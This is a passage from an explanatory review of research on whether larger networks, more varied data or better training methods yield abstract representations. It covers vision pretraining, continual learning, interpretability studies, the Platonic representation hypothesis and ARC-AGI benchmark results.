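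Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of network, with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, on the same 2 billion web images. Their main image-only method was an unmodified DINOv2, which learns by matching its representations of different views of the same picture. To score each network, they froze it, connected it to the same language model and averaged its results on 16 sets of questions.

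With 2 billion weights, CLIP scored 53.0 and the image-only network 50.8. But CLIP largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion weights, while the image-only networks kept improving and led on average from 5 billion. After 8 billion training images, counting repeats, the largest image-only network reached 55.2, close to the 55.4 of SigLIP, a caption-trained model that had processed more than five times as many images.

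Scale helped only when the data were varied enough. Larger image-only networks did no better than smaller ones when trained on ImageNet, a standard set of about a million pictures. The choice of pictures mattered too. CLIP's biggest advantage was on questions about text and charts, so Fan and colleagues trained an image-only network on only the 1.3 per cent of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the total number the same. The 2-billion-weight network's average score rose from 50.8 to 53.7, higher than that of CLIP at the same size.

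A third method, MAE, predicts hidden pixels and also improved steadily with size. It did better than DINOv2 on questions about text and charts but worse on other questions. LeCun may therefore be right that predicting pixels is inefficient, but it doesn't stop a network from improving with scale.

This comparison matched the images and the network sizes. The researchers used each method's standard settings at every size, so better tuning could still shift the results either way. The scores also measure how useful a representation is to a language model, which is not the same as how abstract it is. Still, data and scale largely explained what had looked like a gap between learning methods. The gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 could shrink in the same way, because nobody controlled for data in that comparison.

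### Training a network to recombine

Lake and Baroni, whose SCAN test had shown how badly networks handled new combinations, proposed a solution called meta-learning for compositionality in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Ordinary training gives each word one fixed meaning, so a network can do well by memorising how people use it. Lake and Baroni instead trained a small transformer on many short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one episode, one nonsense word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "repeat three times", but these meanings would change in the next episode.

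Each episode gave the network some example phrases with their translations, followed by new phrases to translate. Meanings memorised in one episode did not help in the next, so the network could do well only by learning how to work out meanings from examples and combine them.

The researchers gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 examples to study. People translated about 81 per cent of the new phrases correctly, and the network about 82 per cent. The network also made similar mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included typical human mistakes in its training. A version of the method solved nearly all of SCAN's "jump" commands, on which the earlier networks had failed, but it still failed on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in its training.

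The architecture and update rule were standard, so the main change was in the data. The result fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that a network learns a general procedure once its training tasks are varied enough. At least for languages like these, it also counters Fodor's claim that neural networks can't combine parts systematically.

The comparison with ordinary training was deliberately unequal, since the ordinary networks never saw the invented languages. Lake and Baroni also had to write the rules that generated those languages, which put human knowledge into the training set. Such rules are easy to write for coloured circles, but nobody knows how to write rules that cover the combinations in law or biology. The trained network was a specialist, like the tiny recursive networks that later did well on the ARC puzzles, so its success is weak evidence about whether the same training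 would improve a large general model. Large language models may already get some of the same benefit from ordinary text, which contains many passages that introduce a new term and then use it.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Learning methods will matter more if developers run short of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. They therefore asked which methods would make the best use of a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited.

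The researchers first trained networks on 200 million tokens in the usual way, by repeating the text and enlarging the network. This soon stopped working because the networks were fitting accidental patterns in the training text. After too many repetitions, the loss on unseen text began to rise, and a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, the same small pull towards zero that speeds up grokking. For the largest networks, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and repetitions tuned together for each size, the loss fell steadily as networks grew:

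loss ≈ 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of weights in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so 3.43 is the lowest loss this approach could reach on 200 million tokens, no matter how large the network is.

The second remedy was an ensemble, in which the researchers trained several networks separately from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Even three networks of 300 million weights each did better than the 3.43 limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that a single network tends to learn one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

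| Method, on the same 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Usual approach, with the best size and number of repetitions | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of networks with 300 million weights | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

All but the first of these figures are extrapolations. The usual approach would need 2.29 times as much text to match the figure for strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the figure for unlimited ensemble and network sizes. Without extrapolating, the researchers achieved smaller gains of 2.09 times for a single network and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five.

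A large ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. The researchers had eight networks generate text, then trained a new network of 300 million weights on a mixture of this text and the original text.

This experiment controlled data more strictly than most, and the usual method was carefully tuned. Compute was deliberately left unmatched because the aim was to find out how to use a surplus of it. The result is hard to credit to either compute or algorithms alone. Under the usual method, more compute eventually made the models worse. Small changes to the method let the models benefit from the extra compute, but the changes would have helped much less without it.

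It is less clear whether the gains persist at large scale. The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict a roughly constant saving beyond that, but the largest models train on thousands of times as much text. One encouraging result comes from further training an existing model with 3 billion weights on mathematical text, where an ensemble of eight that used 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion. Stronger weight decay didn't help there, so the best training method depends on the setting.

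Yunis tried several ways of forcing the members of a language-model ensemble to learn different things, but found no improvement over members that differed only at random, although one of these methods had helped with images. Kim and colleagues also mainly measured the loss on text of the same kind as the training text. Their better models also scored higher on question-answering benchmarks, but the experiment didn't test whether the models' representations had become more abstract.

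### The words a child hears

Two hundred million tokens is roughly 150 million words, which is close to the amount of language a human learns from. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000 times as many words as the child hears. A fivefold saving in data would close only a small part of that gap.

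But the raw ratio is a poor measure of how much worse the learning method is. A large model learns facts about medicine, law and programming that no 13-year-old knows. A child also learns from seeing, acting and talking to people who respond. Evolution has also shaped the child's brain, and nobody knows how many words of training text that replaces.

The BabyLM competition makes a narrower comparison. It limits entrants to training on 100 million words or fewer and tests mostly grammar and simple understanding. In the 2023 round, some of the best entries did better on parts of the evaluation than models trained on trillions of words. So, at least for grammar, a better learning method can make up for having much less text.

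*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports on 31 entries. The winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The best entries changed the architecture, the objective or the training data, but the organisers also found a strong relationship between the compute an entry used and its average score. The rules fixed the number of words but not the compute, so some of the apparent improvement in learning came from training on the same words more times or using larger networks. None of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, which suggests that adding images alone doesn't reproduce a child's advantage.

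These results come from small models tested on fairly basic language skills. They don't show whether the same methods would help a large model learn a new scientific concept from a few examples, which is closer to what people mean when they call human learning efficient.

### Networks that stop learning

All the methods described so far train a network and then stop, which is one of Sutton's complaints about language models. He and his colleagues have shown that continuing with standard training doesn't work well either. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave an image network thousands of tasks in succession, each of which required it to learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as two breeds of animal. The network reached 89 per cent accuracy on early tasks but only 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as a network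 without hidden layers.

The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything, and its weights had grown large. A new network starts with small, random and varied weights, which give gradient descent many possible features to build on. Ordinary training gradually removes this variety without restoring it.

Continual backpropagation keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the layers after it. Every so often, it picks a unit with a very low score and gives it new random input weights. It sets the unit's output weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it protects new units from replacement for a period. With this addition, the network kept its ability to learn through thousands of tasks. The comparison with standard backpropagation is relatively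 fair because both methods used the same data and the extra steps take little computation.

Simpler changes also help. Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights reduced the problem, though less than their own method did. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that combining weight decay, a penalty of this kind, with layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's activity in a steady range, was highly effective on a variety of changing tasks. Most large language models already use both or something similar, so they may have less of this problem than the networks in the original experiment, which were thousands of times smaller.

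Sutton is more confident, and in the Sequoia Capital interview he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the 2024 experiments measured only whether networks lose the ability to learn new skills, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. A network could learn each of the 2,000 tasks and still forget it as soon as the next one began.

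## Measurements inside trained models: whether larger networks hold more abstract representations

LeCun's and Sutton's criticisms are mostly about large language models, and researchers can examine the internal representations of these models as well as test their behavior. If scale produces abstraction, larger models should have more representations that stay the same across languages, wordings and kinds of data. Several studies have found signs of this, but most compare existing models. The larger ones have usually also had more compute, more data and newer training methods, so it is hard to tell whether size or one of these other factors made the difference.

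### How researchers read a representation

A linear probe is a decoder trained on the activity of one layer, as in the decoder test, so it can show what information the layer contains but not whether the network uses it.

Similarity measures compare two networks without choosing a variable in advance. Researchers run the same items through both and check whether items that are close together in one network are also close in the other. Agreement doesn't prove abstraction, because two networks that had both learned the swapped arrangement of coloured shapes would match perfectly even though neither had an abstract code for colour.

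Researchers can also break a network's activity down into features. Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The substitute copies the model imperfectly, and it gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

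To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature and see how the output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin, apparently using features for Texas. They then suppressed those features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. It therefore has something like a slot for the state, and the next step works on whatever fills it. The slot isn't perfectly general, since the researchers had to activate the features for some places that aren't US states more strongly to change the answer. The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin in parallel with the two-step route.

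### Concepts shared between languages

An article from Anthropic describes a test of whether Claude has separate machinery for each language. Researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. This is abstraction in the sense of the decoder test, because the model uses the same representation for questions that share hardly any words.

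Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Storage limits alone would predict the opposite, because a smaller network has less room for separate copies of a concept. But the comparison can't show whether the extra weights, the extra compute or some difference in training caused the greater sharing.

### How a language model follows an abstract rule

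Rules are harder to find inside a network than features. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule in Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it problems such as "cat dog cat, pen sky pen, lamp fish", where the correct next word is "lamp". This pattern is called ABA. In the other pattern, ABB, the last word repeats the second. The words were arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together did not help. The model solved 95 per cent of the problems.

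The researchers traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" connect the last word of each example with the earlier word that it repeats. They pass on the position of that earlier word but not its identity. The final "cat" and the final "pen" therefore get the same code, which amounts to "A".
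2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back at the ends of the completed examples and predict that the next item will also be an A.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word is the A in the current example, and the model produces "lamp".

The test of the first step used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same last word. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but the word plays the part of A in the first and B in the second. Copying the early heads' activity from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. If those heads encoded only the word, copying their activity would have made no difference. The first two groups of heads also produced similar outputs whenever the role was the same, even if the word was different, while the retrieval heads' outputs depended on the word.

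This is unusually strong evidence that a network trained mainly to predict text can represent a rule abstractly and use that representation. But it comes from one large model, so it doesn't show how much scale the mechanism needed.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated the cause by training transformers from scratch on similar problems. These transformers had fewer than 100 million weights but also developed symbol abstraction heads, although they applied the rule to the new words differently from Llama. In the early layers, a probe trained on problems with one rule could identify each word's role in problems with the other rule.

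To measure the strength of the mechanism, the researchers changed the network's activity at the last word of the example, subtracting the average for one rule and adding the average for the other. They then calculated the flip rate, which is the share of problems on which the network, after this change, gave the answer that the other rule requires.

| What changed in the training data | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
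|---|---|---|
| From 200 problems to 100,000 | about 0% | 100% |
| From 50 different tokens to 500 or more | 0% | close to 100% |
| From 2 rules to 10, with 100 tokens | 5% | 95% |

Architecture mattered much less. When the researchers removed three transformer features that might help with handling symbols, one at a time, the flip rate stayed at 90 to 100 per cent. A plain network with no attention reached 100 per cent in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Longer training could also make up for a lack of variety. With only 50 or 100 tokens, the networks first solved the problems in some other way and developed the mechanism much later, much as in grokking.

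On this task, whether a network learned the rule abstractly depended mostly on the variety in the data. Extra training could make up for some missing variety, and a better architecture reduced the compute needed. Li and Webb used transformers of only one size, so they didn't test whether a larger network would have needed less variety.

### Neurons that recur in different models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied models across a wide range of sizes. They ran the same text or images through two independently trained models and looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, that were each other's closest match. They call these Rosetta Neurons. A feature that has a neuron in both models is more likely to reflect the data than an accident of one training run.

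The number of shared neurons followed a power law, in language models with up to 30 billion weights and in vision models with up to 5 billion:

shared neurons ≈ c × (total neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is 40 per cent of that in the smaller network. Untrained networks had very few matches at any size.

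Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as competition among features for neurons. The most useful features each get their own neuron, and the rest are mixed together. If the usefulness of the r-th best feature falls as r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The explanation also predicts that shared neurons become purer as networks grow while the others stay mixed, and the researchers found this in both kinds of model.

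In Pythia, a family of language models, the shared neurons of larger models responded more to code and mathematics and less to ordinary prose. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens, so extra data can't explain the change. Larger networks use more compute on each token, so this is one of the few measurements in which size and compute rose together while data stayed fixed.

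One of the shared neurons in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking JavaScript out of a collection of programs in several languages. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09. A neuron that responds alike to thousands of different JavaScript programs is modestly abstract. But selectivity is a poor measure of abstraction in general, because a neuron that fired only for one exact sentence would be as selective as possible without being abstract.

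### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed the much broader hypothesis that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one representation of the world. They named it after Plato, who compared the things people perceive to shadows of a truer reality. Photographs and sentences both record the same world, so a network that models either well enough should recover the same underlying structure.

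"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect larger models to converge on similar representations. The more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it. And training tends to favor simple solutions, which makes idiosyncratic ones less likely.

To measure convergence, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

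score = average of (number of items on both lists) / 10

Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement with some noise or as weak agreement. They also accepted that scale might be sufficient for convergence but inefficient. Because they compared existing models, their results can't be used to separate the effects of size, data and training method on the score.

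### Retests of the hypothesis

Part of the apparent convergence came from the measures. Some similarity scores rise as networks get wider, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and recalculating the scores many times:

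corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Here s is the original score, and τ is a level that scores from shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. If τ is 0.4, an original score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

The correction cut the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of the overall layout, but left it near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that it is unclear how to interpret this contrast, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in whether they look at close neighbours or the overall layout.

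*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the nearest-neighbour score. With only 1,024 pictures in the pool, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the pool grew to 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly large pools, so a large pool doesn't by itself make the measure useless. The score between vision and language models also held steady if the lists of neighbours grew with the pool, to 1 per cent of its size. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

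Disagreement between models over details is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis than for the claim that models learn abstract representations. In one of their illustrations, a vision model matches a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches it with another of the same make. Both models could still have an abstract representation of "car". Another of their results is a bigger problem for the case for scale. They tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer went with representations closer to the vision model's, although the earlier trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction.

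All these scores compare how representations are laid out, which may not affect what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a causal test. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately lines up these directions across vision and language models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision–language model's activity for one region of an image, the vision–language model reported the corresponding object there. This is better evidence of a usable common code than overlapping lists of neighbours, but the match is less surprising because the vision–language model had also learned from text.

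### A small JEPA against much larger language models

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) claim that a small model represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. A JEPA learns to match the representations of two views of the same thing. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the choice of views decides whether networks converge on similar representations. Two people's captions of one photograph share only the scene, while two damaged copies of one caption also share its wording, which a vision model has no access to.

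Their theorem covers an idealised world with a finite number of scenes. Suppose one JEPA trains on pictures and another on text, and the same scenes count as matching for both. The two networks then solve the same problem from different kinds of data, so if the best solution is unique up to a rotation, they must learn the same representation up to a rotation. The researchers treat next-token prediction as a similar method with poor views, because the start of a document and its continuation share an author's style as well as a subject.

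The test used photographs that each had five captions written by people. In the 32 main directions of each network's representation, the scene accounted for 80 per cent of what the JEPA encoded, compared with 61 per cent for a next-token predictor trained on the same captions. The rest came from the particular caption. This is close to a direct measure of abstraction, since it shows how far a representation stays the same when only the description changes.

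For the larger comparison, they trained networks on text about 940 million web images and scored them against a vision model on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items.

| Text model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA that matches different texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction on the JEPA's texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
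| JEPA that matches altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |

The JEPA's win over the large language models is less impressive than it looks. The lead amounts to about 0.3 of a neighbour out of ten, on a score that Koepke and colleagues found to capture only broad categories. An image-captioning program also wrote two of every three texts, so the JEPA indirectly received information from the pictures. In a smaller test without the program, it scored 0.060 instead of 0.107. A higher score also doesn't make the small network more capable, since it only encodes text and can't answer questions.

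The comparison among the three small networks is more useful, because they had the same texts and the same number of training samples. The researchers tuned only their own method, but the gap is large. The JEPA was also given information about which texts described the same image. In the experiment with human captions, the researchers trained the next-token prediction network on pairs of captions from the same image too, but its score rose only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the JEPA scored 0.062. The training objective itself therefore seems to matter.

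More data also did almost nothing for one method but helped the other. As the training set grew from texts about 0.41 million images to texts about 50.9 million, a small JEPA that matched altered copies stayed between 0.054 and 0.057, while the same network matching different texts about one image rose from 0.090 to 0.115. Few measurements inside networks vary scale and method separately like this.

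### Good answers without good abstractions

A network can also give the right answers without an abstract code. In another of Li and Webb's experiments, each token always played the same role during training, so the networks could solve the problems by memorising which tokens were As and which were Bs. They scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary test problems, but their flip rate was near zero. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, they failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded even with the roles reversed, which again suggests that variety makes a network more likely to learn the general rule.

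Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics in 2025. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' paths accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best fitted these answers made little physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but gave it no consistent notion of force. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the law behind its data, although this result doesn't prove that a larger network would fail in the same way.

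Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, also in 2025, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the first network could alter a meaningful feature of the image, such as how far the mouth was open, while similar changes in the second caused distortions that didn't match any meaningful feature. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's organisation fractured and entangled, because it splits one concept into unconnected pieces and mixes it with others.

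Koepke and colleagues cite the work as evidence that networks can behave alike while their representations differ. No test of the finished picture could tell these two networks apart. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because a network that draws only one picture gains nothing from representing a mouth in a way that would carry over to other faces, whereas a language model must handle an enormous variety of text.

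## Results on ARC, a test of abstraction from a few examples

A network can answer familiar questions well without an abstract representation, so a harder test uses rules it has never seen. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Developers have since tried methods ranging from a program that needs half a minute on an ordinary processor to the largest language models, so the results are some of the most direct evidence of how much extra compute helps.

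### Chollet's case for measuring how a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the test, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can write the solution into the program, or collect so much training data that hardly any case is new to the system. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. Without its details, his definition is a ratio, averaged over many tasks:

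intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how far a new problem goes beyond what the training covered. Compute isn't part of the ratio, so a learner can use a lot of it on a single puzzle without penalty. But a model that has trained on much of the internet has a large denominator, to the extent that the text is relevant to the puzzles.

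Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, so Chollet tried to hold them roughly equal. The puzzles draw only on "core knowledge" that nearly all people share, such as objects, counting, movement and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples.

### A worked puzzle

A puzzle might have two examples and one test. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 is the black background, and slashes separate the rows of each grid.

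| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2200 / 2003 / 0003 | 2200 / 2000 / 0000 |
| Example 2 | 2020 / 0000 / 2033 | 0000 / 0000 / 0033 |
| Test | 4007 / 4077 / 0070 | ? |

Several rules explain the first example: keep colour 2, keep the leftmost shape, keep the topmost shape, or keep the colour that fills the most cells. The second example rules out all of them, because the 2s there are leftmost, topmost and most numerous, yet they disappear. "Keep the largest connected shape" fits both examples, so the answer is 0007 / 0077 / 0070. To find this rule, a solver has to represent size in the same way for every colour and position, and identify size as the property that matters from two examples.

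Real puzzles are usually bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A solver has two attempts and must get every cell right, so guessing scores almost nothing.

### Three versions of the test

Most of the rules in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, are about as simple as this one. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules, as Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They report that people spend a median of 2.3 minutes on a puzzle.

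ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level of a game:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1 per cent for that level. If it needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. The count includes only actions that change the game, so thinking longer between moves does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight.

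The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical person would also score below 100 per cent. Someone who took 15 actions where that player took 10 would score 44 per cent. A model can finish the games and still score low if it takes many more actions than the human. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions also exaggerates progress in the middle of the scale. A system that went from taking ten times as many actions as the human to 1.25 times as many would rise from 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

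### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, after four more years of growth in pretraining. Chollet took this as strong evidence that a model doesn't learn to handle new rules from a bigger pretraining run.

But those scores came from asking the model for the answer directly. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a different approach by Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public puzzles. Pretraining had apparently given GPT-4o many of the concepts it needed, and the extra compute and checking the programs against the examples made it possible to find the right combination.

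In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much test-time compute. The extra compute was enormously expensive, but it removed about half of the remaining errors with the same weights. This comparison is better evidence of what compute alone does than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, and had included most of the public training puzzles in its training data.

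The cost of high scores soon fell. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* puts the cost of o3's 75.7 per cent at $200 a puzzle and reports that Berman's program reached 79.6 per cent in 2025 for $8.42 a puzzle. The program had a language model propose rules in plain English, test them on the examples and improve the best ones over several rounds.

The same pattern held on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent on its own and 54 per cent inside Poetiq's program, which made it check and revise its answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. By July 2026 the extra program was unnecessary. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the model scored above 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

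Chollet's argument about pretraining has held up fairly well, because the big gains came after developers changed how models trained and let them work on each problem. His argument has failed as a forecast that large language models would stay poor at handling new rules.

### Nine months of ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI and Google models have also been tested in set-ups that preserve their reasoning from one move to the next.

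| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

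The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Growth in training compute is unlikely to explain this rise by itself. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs would little more than double in the half-year between the first scores and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have made a bigger jump than the average, and squaring the score makes any improvement look sudden. But changes in how the models train and use test-time compute seem more likely to have caused most of the rise. The companies don't publish enough about either to be sure.

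The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games played by the early models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did but couldn't combine such observations into a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its sixth move that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy the target picture. The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 identified a game about key combinations as Breakout because it had bricks at the top and something like a paddle.

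GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves, according to ARC Prize. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that the model abstracts rules, at least in the reasoning it produces while it plays, but it doesn't show whether the network's weights hold an equally clean representation.

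### Keeping the model's reasoning between moves

GPT-6 Astra's results also separate three things that people often group together as "scale": the model, the amount of reasoning and the software that manages the model's memory. In the standard set-up, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. It also cut the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model reasoned more before each move and finished the games in fewer moves. When the model could keep its reasoning, effort made little difference, and it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent at every setting from medium up, for less than $20,000.

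Because the weights were the same throughout, much of what looked like an inability to learn the games was the loss of conclusions the model had already reached. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent has the same explanation, since the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

Such software may add human ingenuity to a model's results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but rules out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An earlier test with Duke University supports this distinction. With hand-made software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the software's designers knew and 0 per cent on one that they didn't. Keeping a model's reasoning meets Chollet's standard because it contains no information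 about the games and helps on all of them.

### Small networks trained from scratch

Small models can also do well. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a list of numbers that serves as scratch paper. The network updates the scratch paper several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the scratch paper to revise the draft. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds. ARC Prize reports that TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

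Isaac Liao's CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It starts each puzzle untrained and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, to find the shortest description of the examples. This method applies the compression argument from learning theory and counts the network's own description as part of the length. CompressARC solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

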